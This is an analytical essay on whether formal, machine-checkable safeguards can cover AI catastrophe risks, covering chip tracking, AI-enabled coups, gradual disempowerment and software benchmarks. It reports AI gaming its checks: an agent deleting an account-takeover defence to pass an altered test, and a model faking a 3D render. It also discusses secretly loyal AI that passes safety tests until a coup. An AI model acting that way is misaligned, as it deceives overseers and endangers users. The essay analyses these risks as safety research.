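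All these guarantees depend on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copies it, a cheap device in Singapore can answer the server while the chip works in Beijing. The mathematics would still be correct, but it would give the location of the key rather than the chip. Dickson raises the same problem when he asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular device, but accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

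The success of HACMS offers least reassurance here, because its outside attackers were trying to break in by radio, whereas a smuggler has the chip on a bench and can spend months taking it apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of current server processors. They could also use such keys to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. No proof about the processors' software would have prevented this, because the attack read signals passing between the processor and its memory. Designers can put a chip in an enclosure that destroys the key when someone opens it, but they can test the enclosure only against the attacks they think of.

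A working location check is closer than a tamper-proof one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies to the company's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. A more ambitious design, flexHEG, which Ammann and Dalrymple helped write, would put the AI chip and a small rule-checking processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The flexHEG designs published in 2025 were plans for hardware that engineers had yet to build and test against attacks.

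Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required exporters to add location verification to advanced chips within 180 days of its becoming law. Such a short deadline favours software on existing chips over new tamper-resistant hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips made for the Chinese market could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a "kill switch" and argued that adding one would give hackers a new way to attack them. A voluntary location check avoids much of that objection, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

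## Which catastrophes avoid every chokepoint

Smuggling AI chips breaks a rule, so a gate could catch it, but some catastrophes might happen without anyone breaking a rule. Coverage, the share of total risk that passes through guarded chokepoints, therefore depends on how each catastrophe would come about. The table sorts four catastrophes that AI safety researchers often discuss by whether someone has to take a step that a precise rule could forbid.

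| Catastrophe | Step a gate could refuse | Route that avoids the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Making the DNA | Taking a live virus from a laboratory |
| Attack on infrastructure | Sending equipment a damaging command | Attacking the equipment by hand |
| Seizure of power | Using force without authority | Giving orders that are legal, or look it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | None, unless people first outlaw some uses of AI | Every route |

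### Pandemics and power cuts

Someone who wants to start a pandemic with an engineered virus has to choose a design, obtain the DNA, turn it into live virus, grow enough of it and release it. An AI model can refuse to help with the design, and a DNA company can refuse the order if its screening works. The later steps are harder to guard because vaccine makers use the same incubators and growth media, and an attacker can release a virus by walking through an airport.

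Some routes require no DNA order. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 spread around the world. It probably came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. If it came from a trial, somebody had authorised every step before the outbreak.

Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a backstop for viruses that get past the gate. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in large numbers of samples to look for proteins that might let a virus into human cells, and clinics could make antibodies that scientists had designed in advance. This could help limit an outbreak, though not prevent one, whether the virus came from a freezer or a synthesizer, provided its proteins were on the watch list.

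Gates suit infrastructure better, because engineers understand the equipment that an attacker has to damage. But a gate still needs the right rule. In December 2015 hackers used stolen passwords to log in to three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers with the operators' own software and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A gate that accepted any command with valid credentials would have allowed the attack.

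A rule about the equipment can work no matter who sends the command. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by repeatedly disconnecting it from the grid and reconnecting it out of step. A device that lets the breaker close only when the generator and the grid are within, say, 10 degrees of each other in their cycles would block this attack. It wouldn't have stopped the gunmen who damaged 17 transformers near San Jose in 2013, but network attacks are easier to repeat because gunmen have to travel to each substation. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Rules about equipment probably provide the most coverage against network attacks on physical equipment.

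### Coups made of valid orders

The order for a coup may come from someone entitled to give orders, even though the acts involved, such as soldiers arresting members of parliament, seem easy to forbid. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a national emergency, and requires the president to lift it if a majority of the assembly asks. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, gave part of the credit for the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

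In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy, because a coup would no longer need many human supporters, including soldiers.

In one scenario, a head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems loyal to that person alone. Buying the systems is ordinary procurement. Each later order has the right credentials, and orders to guard a television station or close a road look much the same during a coup as during a flood. A gate might detect an order to fire on the parliament, but by then the leader may control everything else.

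In another scenario, the head of an AI company secretly trains military robots to be loyal to him. They pass their safety tests and obey the army until the day of the coup. The secret training is forbidden, and it happens early enough that detecting it could prevent the coup. But nobody can yet write a check for it, because a program can't read a model's loyalties from its billions of internal numbers.

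The third danger is that a few officials or executives keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. Verified software could stop some of the break-ins. Planning and persuasion are legal, and the experiments on political conversation suggest persuasion would work.

### Losing influence one lawful step at a time

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that needs no plotters in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting someone to vote for a candidate. It is less help with goals they can't measure, such as helping that person work out whether the candidate would create the kind of society they want. A police force that relied on such systems might eventually reduce complaints and make people feel safer by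 hiding its failures. Christiano thought people would keep getting richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because by then almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that opposed reversing them.

Christiano presented this as what might happen if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Later accounts put more weight on competition. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and have no commercial reason to protect people. The fullest account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state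 even if each AI system did what it was asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that societies serve people partly because they need people. Voters and shoppers influence governments and companies deliberately. But companies also need workers, armies need soldiers and ideas need people to repeat them, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

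In the economy, a company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper or faster, and its rivals have to follow or lose business. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, and they can spend mainly because they earn wages. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to serve other automated companies. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. Growth figures might look excellent, and people might still be well off if they own shares or receive a state income. In the worse case, automated businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

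In culture, people choose AI friends, teachers and therapists because they are patient and always available. AI systems also write, recommend and summarise more of what people read. In the past, a custom or ideology that ruined its community tended to die out with it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will weaken once AI systems can keep an idea going without human believers.

The state has depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Automated police wouldn't hesitate as the South Korean soldiers did. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted, interpreted and applied laws too complicated for voters to follow.

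The state may not be able to correct the economy, or culture the state, because a remedy in one can weaken another. If a government pays an income to everyone whose job AI has taken, they can eat, but they now depend on the government, which no longer needs them. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also use the money to lobby against limits on it.

A gate is hard to place on this route. A firm automates its accounts, a ministry automates its benefits office, a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot, and a parliament asks an AI to draft a bill. A checker would have no grounds to refuse any of these, because each is legal and somebody wants it.

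A limit on the total handed to AI might work better than a limit on each step. Suppose people make all of a country's important decisions today, and each year they hand AI a tenth of the decisions they still make. A rule that allowed a tenth a year would never block a transfer, and after 20 years people would make only 12 percent of the decisions. A rule that people must always make at least half would stop the process in the seventh year. But a program enforcing that rule would have to count important decisions and identify who made each one, and it would classify a minister who signed whatever an AI drafted as a person deciding.

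Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things like the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. They also discuss mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and limits on the assets AI systems can own. Some of these rules could be precise enough for a gate to enforce. For example, a bank's software could refuse to open an account without a verified human owner. Gates could block parts of this route, but people would first have to outlaw something useful, and keep it outlawed while companies looked for ways around the law and countries without it grew richer. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

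Ammann defends formal guarantees, and she is also the third of the paper's six authors. The two positions are compatible because they concern different routes. She defends guarantees for things like viruses, power grids and chips, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the slow route. A sceptic can't embarrass the defenders just by pointing to catastrophes that gates would miss, because at least one leading defender helped write the best description of one. Her authorship isn't evidence for either view, though.

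How far the slow route lowers overall coverage depends on its share of the total risk. If gates cover 70 percent of all other risk and the slow route makes up a tenth of the total, coverage is 63 percent. If the slow route makes up half, coverage is 35 percent. Critch estimated in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. On that estimate, the slow route would make up at least half of total extinction risk, however likely the other catastrophes were. But this is one researcher's judgement, and no data could confirm it.

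Kulveit and colleagues give no probability, and they rely heavily on historical comparisons that support different conclusions. Norway has stayed democratic since it found oil in 1969, which suggests that established institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But Norway is an imperfect test because it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption. A financial crash or a public backlash could interrupt it and give people time to change course.

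### What gates could still do

Defenders can reply that power eventually has to be exercised physically. Even a dictator with an automated army has to move vehicles and lock doors, and those machines could be built to work only with proof of authority. An order to deploy armed robots inside the country might need digital signatures from any three of five officials, with the president, the speaker of the parliament and the chief justice among the five. Cryptographers already know how to build this, and a small trusted checker could enforce it. If South Korea's army had consisted of such robots, Yoon could not have sent it to the assembly without signatures from two other officials.

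The rule has weaknesses that a proof wouldn't reveal. A president who can lawfully appoint three of the five officials can satisfy it alone. Generals would want an override in case of invasion, and whoever held the override could use it for a coup. The government would also have to install a device designed to restrain it, and later governments would have to leave the device in place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make a single hidden loyalty less dangerous. Confirming that the suppliers are independent takes an investigation, not just a count.

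Authorisation gives less protection against a gradual loss of influence. If automated police evict people under a law that an AI drafted and a parliament passed without understanding it, all the signatures will be valid. The harm counts towards coverage because it passes through the gate, but the risk remains because the rule permits it. Christiano also imagined military leaders whose automated forces ignore their orders, which a device that refuses unauthorised acts can't prevent because it can't make anyone carry out an order.

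A more modest reply is that secure infrastructure gives politics more time. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that preventing large-scale havoc may be critical to society's ability to steer through the transition to advanced AI. History gives this some support. Hitler's government used the 1933 parliament fire as its reason to suspend civil liberties, so preventing a disaster can also deny someone a pretext. Christiano expected that a sudden, unrecoverable failure of automated systems would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, so a power grid that survives the cyberattack removes one such occasion. Grid operators also have their own reason to install the gate, since they lose money in a blackout.

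Politicians might also use the time better. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects one urgent AI problem after another to crowd out longer-term questions (*The Silent Consensus*, 2026). Fewer emergencies would leave more room for those questions. However, organisations will keep delegating to AI during the extra time the gates provide, and may do so faster if the gates make AI safer to use. A city that wouldn't let an unverified AI run its water supply might let a verified one do it, and later lose the staff who knew how to run it.

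The third reply is that checkable guarantees could help rivals make agreements even if they don't trust each other. One of Ammann's examples is a guarantee that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A company could prove this while keeping the model's design secret by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. She thinks it would be much harder to build such trust on ordinary safety tests, because rivals would want to see commercially and strategically sensitive data before believing the results.

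Whether this helps depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both limit their AI and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country believes with probability q that its rival will limit its AI, it expects 3q from doing the same and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, from racing. It should therefore limit its AI if q is above one half, so a proof that raised q from 0.4 to 0.9 would change its decision. But if racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better by 1 whatever q was. The proof could then help only by exposing cheats so that others could punish them.

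This reply applies more broadly than the other two, because Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI's influence will work only if countries coordinate. But an agreement to cap computation is easier to verify than one to keep people in charge. Good verification can also help willing governments carry out an agreement, but it can't make later governments want to keep it. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

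### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI on purpose. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. According to Mills, supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once a machine is demonstrably safer, keeping a person in charge causes avoidable deaths. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

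Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The news site Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

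Nobody in this argument proposed breaking a law. A gate could enforce Amodei's distinction only if somebody could specify where a task ends and government begins. An AI that orders one hospital's surgical waiting list is doing a task, but if every hospital in the country uses the same model, it in effect determines whether pain counts for more than lost work, which is a political decision that no single hospital or minister has handed over.

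The companies' own work raises the same difficulty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of its next model. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes, so the principle is far from a specification.

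Some people in the industry don't expect anyone to choose a limit. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson, Ball urged listeners to reject a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. He said the consensus existed because people thought this was inevitable rather than good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who dislikes the idea of AI ruling people but sees no alternative once superintelligence exists. These are anecdotes, but people who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to design a rule against it or to defend one that others propose.

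On 30 November Amodei committed Anthropic to a rule he has suggested, which requires a wait between training a frontier model and using it for AI research. He set the wait at 14 days, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic chose that length itself and can change it. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

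## Whether importance and formalizability are really opposed

Anyone can check whether Anthropic has waited 14 days, but no program can check whether that is long enough. Cases like this can't establish that decisions get harder to formalize as they get more important, even if they make it easy to believe, because somebody chose them. Writers on management chose mergers and motorways as examples, while defenders of formal verification chose helicopters and operating-system kernels. Even if the correlation is real, the sceptics' explanation for it may be wrong.

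### Informality by choice

Simon's definition of nonprogrammed decisions makes the claim partly circular, but it also suggests that a decision's importance can itself keep it informal. In a remark quoted by Gorry and Scott Morton, he says that an important decision may deserve "a custom-tailored treatment". People may be able to specify some important decisions but choose not to because so much is at stake, whereas the sceptics think these decisions stay informal because nobody can specify them.

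A company's directors might spend months discussing where to build a £500 million factory even if a model could settle the question in an afternoon, because they have to answer to shareholders for the result and may not want to say that a program chose the site. An observer would record an informal decision. But Gorry and Scott Morton class factory location as a largely structured decision, so the directors could have formalized it. Evidence about how managers work, such as the small effect of early computers on senior management, shows only which decisions managers have formalized.

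High stakes can also push people towards formal methods, since 20 person-years of proof are easier to justify for a helicopter than for a toaster. But the value of formalizing a decision depends on how often it comes up as well as on its size. Suppose it costs £1 million to formalize one type of decision, and doing so saves 5 percent of the money at stake each time. A company that makes a million decisions worth £100 each has £100 million at stake and would save £5 million, so it should formalize them. A company that makes a single decision worth £10 million would save only £500,000, which doesn't cover the cost. The large decision would therefore stay informal while the small ones were formalized, even though both types were equally easy to specify.

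Gorry and Scott Morton also noticed that problems such as stock control are much the same in many organisations, so many people work on them and a company can adapt a model that others have built. Managers tend to see an unstructured problem as peculiar to their own company, which then has to pay the full cost of building a model.

Someone could test the two explanations against each other by asking a team of modellers to formalize decisions that boards made informally. If the team succeeded with decisions about factories and tanker fleets but failed with mergers, the sceptics' explanation would hold only for mergers.

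### Decisions that drop out of sight

On early railways, a signalman could set the points for one train and then wave on another that was about to cross its path. In 1856 the British engineer John Saxby patented a way of linking the levers so that nobody could set conflicting points and signals. An 1889 law let the government order railway companies to fit this *interlocking* on passenger lines. Railways must still determine whether each train can safely proceed, and lives depend on the answer, but nobody would list this among the important decisions of the day. People are equally unlikely to list a flight computer overriding a command that would stall an airliner, or a browser blocking a connection to a site it can't verify as the customer's bank.

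If people stop counting decisions once engineers have dealt with them, important decisions will look less formalizable than they are. Imagine 1,000 decisions, with 250 in each combination of important or unimportant and formalizable or not, so that importance and formalizability are unrelated. Suppose engineers have settled 90 percent of the important formalizable decisions and nobody counts those any more. Of the 275 formalizable decisions still counted, 25 are important, or 9 percent, compared with 50 percent of the unformalizable ones.

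A different filter reverses the result. The head of a large organisation rarely sees a decision that is both unimportant and easy to automate. If leaders see only decisions that are important or can't be formalized, then all the formalizable decisions they see are important, but only half of the others are.

| | All decisions | Engineers have settled most important formalizable ones | Leaders see only what is important or can't be automated |
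|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizable, important | 250 | 25 | 250 |
| Formalizable, unimportant | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Not formalizable, important | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Not formalizable, unimportant | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| **Important share of formalizable** | 50% | 9% | 100% |
| **Important share of the rest** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can seem related among hospital patients, because either one can put a person in hospital.

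Both filters may operate at once. A leader would then see 25 formalizable decisions, all important, and 500 that resist formalization, half of them important. Importance and formalizability would still be positively correlated, contrary to the sceptics' view. But the leader would probably notice that 250 of the 275 important decisions, or 91 percent, resisted formalization, and might well agree with the sceptics. The leader could easily overlook that all 250 unimportant decisions resisted it too.

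The numbers are invented, but they show how experienced people could honestly report a link that doesn't exist. The filters may also affect published data. Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that executives' tasks scored lowest for AI training, but the tasks they scored came from present-day occupations, which no longer include tasks that machines have taken over completely. If engineers prioritized important tasks, such data would make important work look harder to formalize than it has been.

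Which decisions to count depends on the question. People choosing what to work on next need to count only the decisions that are still open, and the sceptics may be right about those. But judging whether formal methods can prevent disasters also requires counting the decisions that interlocking already makes.

### What could make the link real

If a sample free of both filters still showed that important decisions were less formalizable, several features that often accompany importance could explain it. Gorry and Scott Morton's contrast between strategic planning and operational control includes some of these features. Unlike strategic planners, operational managers rarely disagree about their goals, and they have often had years to define the problem.

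A decision with wider effects needs a larger world model, and one with a longer horizon gives people fewer chances to test the model. A manager who learns the result of each decision after a week can see about 2,000 results in a 40-year career, but one who has to wait ten years will see only four.

A model of a decision has to include many more possibilities when other people can react to it. If each of five rivals can respond in three ways, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations of responses, and over three rounds there are more than 14 million possible sequences. A computer can search them all, but the search will miss possibilities if the rivals can respond in ways the model leaves out. When people disagree about the goal, even a complete model doesn't show which option to choose.

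These features don't all have the same effect. Deflecting an asteroid could matter to everyone alive, and engineers might have to start decades before the impact. But asteroids don't react to plans, and hardly anyone would dispute that an impact should be prevented. Before NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, it defined success as changing the asteroid's 12-hour orbit by at least 73 seconds. The crash changed it by about 32 minutes. Wide effects and a long horizon therefore don't make a decision hard to formalize when the physics is well understood.

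Disputed goals and other people's reactions seem to be stronger causes of a decision being hard to formalize, but trivial decisions can involve both. Members of a chess club may disagree about which evening to meet, and some may leave if they lose the vote. If these are the real causes, importance only tends to accompany them, unless it also produces them.

Elections suggest that a procedure sometimes needs a longer specification when more is at stake. Counting votes for the chair of a chess club takes the same arithmetic as counting votes for a president. But many more people have a reason to tamper with a presidential election, so its organisers also have to specify who may handle the ballots, how to store them and what to do if a machine has been hacked.

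High stakes can make a decision harder to specify by attracting adversaries, but a designer can sometimes write a rule that covers whatever the adversaries do. Colorado began using *risk-limiting audits* statewide in 2017. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, and keep sampling until they have strong enough evidence for the result or have counted every ballot by hand. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a preset chance, such as 95 percent, of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result. This guarantee holds no matter who attacked the machines or how, as long as nobody has tampered with the paper ballots.

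Competition could create a different kind of link between importance and being hard to formalize. Catalini and colleagues predict that when AI can do a measurable task cheaply, wages for it will fall towards the cost of computing, no matter how much training or prestige the work used to involve. They expect profits to move to scarcer things, such as reliable data for checking AI's work and a willingness to insure the results. If they are right, whatever still distinguishes one company from another will tend to be hard to formalize.

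When rivals adopt the same formula, it gives less of an advantage, but the stakes don't necessarily fall. If two supermarket chains each earn £50 million a year, the first to restock by formula might take £10 million from the other. When the second catches up, both return to £50 million, but a chain that then stopped using the formula would still lose £10 million. Similarly, no airline sells more tickets because its flight computers prevent stalls, yet removing that protection could kill hundreds of people. Competition therefore supports the sceptics when importance means getting ahead of rivals, but not when it means how much harm a bad decision could do.

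### What made software tasks hard to formalize

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) measured what makes real tasks hard to formalize in *SpecGuard*. They altered the tests for 349 programming tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from requests to open-source projects, so that the tests contradicted the written requests. One request says that years should always have four digits, so that the year 1 appears as 0001, but the altered test requires 001.

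An AI agent reads the request and the existing code, without seeing the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third identifies which part of the specification each test concerns. If Lean confirms that the specification fails a test, the agents have a certificate that no program can satisfy both. The certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the translations. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates were faithful to the task.

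With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the system certified 51.1 percent of the contradictions. The rate varied greatly with what the specification had to represent.

| What the specification had to represent | Tasks | Contradictions certified |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes to stored information | 18 | 68.5% |
| Only the inputs | 81 | 63.4% |
| The behaviour of the surrounding software framework | 202 | 51.0% |
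| Behaviour outside the available software | 5 | 40.0% |
| Particular data in the project's files | 28 | 25.0% |
| A substantial algorithm | 15 | 17.8% |

Some of these groups are very small, but the failures differed in a way that fits the conditions for formalizability. The system seems to have failed on substantial algorithms mainly because of the work involved. It reached no verdict in 68.9 percent of those runs and the wrong verdict in only 2.2 percent. When the answer depended on particular data, the system's verdict was wrong in 27.4 percent of runs, which suggests that it often had a poor model of the project.

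In other tasks, nobody had stated the requirement. In one, the request was about stacking matrices side by side, but the altered test checked multiplying them. The certification rate was 32 percent in these 51 tasks, compared with 55 percent when the request covered the behaviour that the test checked.

Biyani and Dvijotham also traced 69 percent of 99 wrong verdicts to the step that matches the specification with the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking. Certification rose from 51.1 to 67.0 percent when the agents could compare the original tests with the altered ones, which made the disputed behaviour easier to find. The system did less well on 22 genuine contradictions from GitHub, certifying eight and reaching no verdict on 12.

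The study didn't label tasks by their stakes, so its results can't show whether important tasks are harder to formalize. The paper's own examples suggest that stakes vary. In one, a badly formatted year is a nuisance, but in another, an agent satisfied an altered test by removing a defence against attackers taking over users' accounts. Researchers could label each task by whether a mistake would put users' data at risk, then compare certification rates within each row of the table. Even a clear result would apply only to programming tasks that already have tests, and not to decisions about mergers or treaties.

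### Progress on work that people judge

If AI learns best where a program can score its work, it should improve more slowly on tasks that only people can judge. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the two kinds of scoring on the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found none ready to use.

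Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, compared with the 1.3 hours it took to do a task from scratch. The model had therefore saved some work, but less than the automatic score suggested.

The sample was tiny, and METR's own staff did the judging. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 contributions from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written contributions that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI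 contributions that passed the tests.

Scores based on the developers' decisions also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. When the researchers counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can revise their work after criticism.

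Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so the test may reject other valid solutions. METR found this in only one of the 27 issues it examined, so leniency was the larger problem in its sample.

Programmers can at least write some useful tests for their code. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) studied work that is harder to check, including animation, architecture and product design. They collected 240 projects, most of them real jobs that freelancers had completed, with a median price of $200 and an average of 29 hours' work. They first tried marking AI's attempts against a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. So they asked people to judge whether a reasonable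 client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. Some of the rise came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Agents could also spend up to 24 hours on each project. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

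This is about as fast as progress on some work that a program can mark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When it appeared in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025 a model had solved 40.7 percent of the problems in the three easier tiers. Both benchmarks went from almost nothing to about 41 percent in 13 months, with mathematics roughly a year ahead. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the designers of each benchmark chose how hard to make it. Still, AI can improve quickly at work that nobody knows how to specify.

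Checking the work has been harder to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice, and AI judges can't yet operate the design software reliably. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them even though it greatly overrates them.

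These benchmarks are weaker evidence about strategy or institutional design. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are well defined and separate from any company's wider plans. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people or waiting to see the result. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete have similar limits. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that its tasks involve no interaction with other agents and that automatic scoring reduces "the need for sensible value judgments". The benchmarks leave out most of what seems to make important decisions hard to formalize. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work included more of it, and even the best models fell short.

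### A study that could settle it

The Remote Labor Index records the price of each project, which allows a crude comparison between AI's success rate and the stakes. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate was no lower on projects that had taken a person longer. Brand and Burnham note that freelancers' pay rose with their hours, so AI probably did about as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. But price mostly reflects the labour involved, and a $200 warning label for a medicine could matter far more than a $10,000 animation.

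A proper test would rate the same decisions separately for stakes, leverage and formalizability. Researchers would draw a random sample of decisions from several kinds of organisation, including decisions that machines now make, so that neither filter could distort the result. One group of experts would estimate each decision's stakes and leverage without knowing what the study was about.

For each decision, two other experts would try to formalize it by independently writing a program to check the options, as in Bercovich's test for specifications. The researchers would measure how often the programs agreed on new cases. Since two experts can make the same mistake, the researchers would also ask the people affected whether they wanted the options that passed. This would measure whether people can formalize a decision, whether or not they have chosen to do so in practice.

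To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of size r, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study would need about

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

decisions, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a modest correlation of 0.2, that is 194 decisions. For a weak one of 0.1, it is about 780. Writing two checkers for each would be expensive, but AI systems could do much of the programming.

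The researchers would also record how often each decision comes up, how long its results take to appear, how many people can react to it and how much the people affected disagree about its goal. If important decisions were less formalizable overall, but no less formalizable than unimportant ones with the same features, then importance would not directly make decisions hard to specify. It might still do so indirectly, by attracting opponents as a presidential election does. To find out, researchers would have to follow decisions whose stakes had changed, such as a local rule that a national government later adopted.

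If the correlation appeared only after the researchers removed the decisions that machines make, it would be a product of selection. Finding those decisions would be the hardest part of the sampling, because organisations rarely keep lists of choices people no longer make. Old job manuals would help. For example, a signalman's rulebook from before interlocking describes decisions about points and signals that the levers later made impossible to get wrong.
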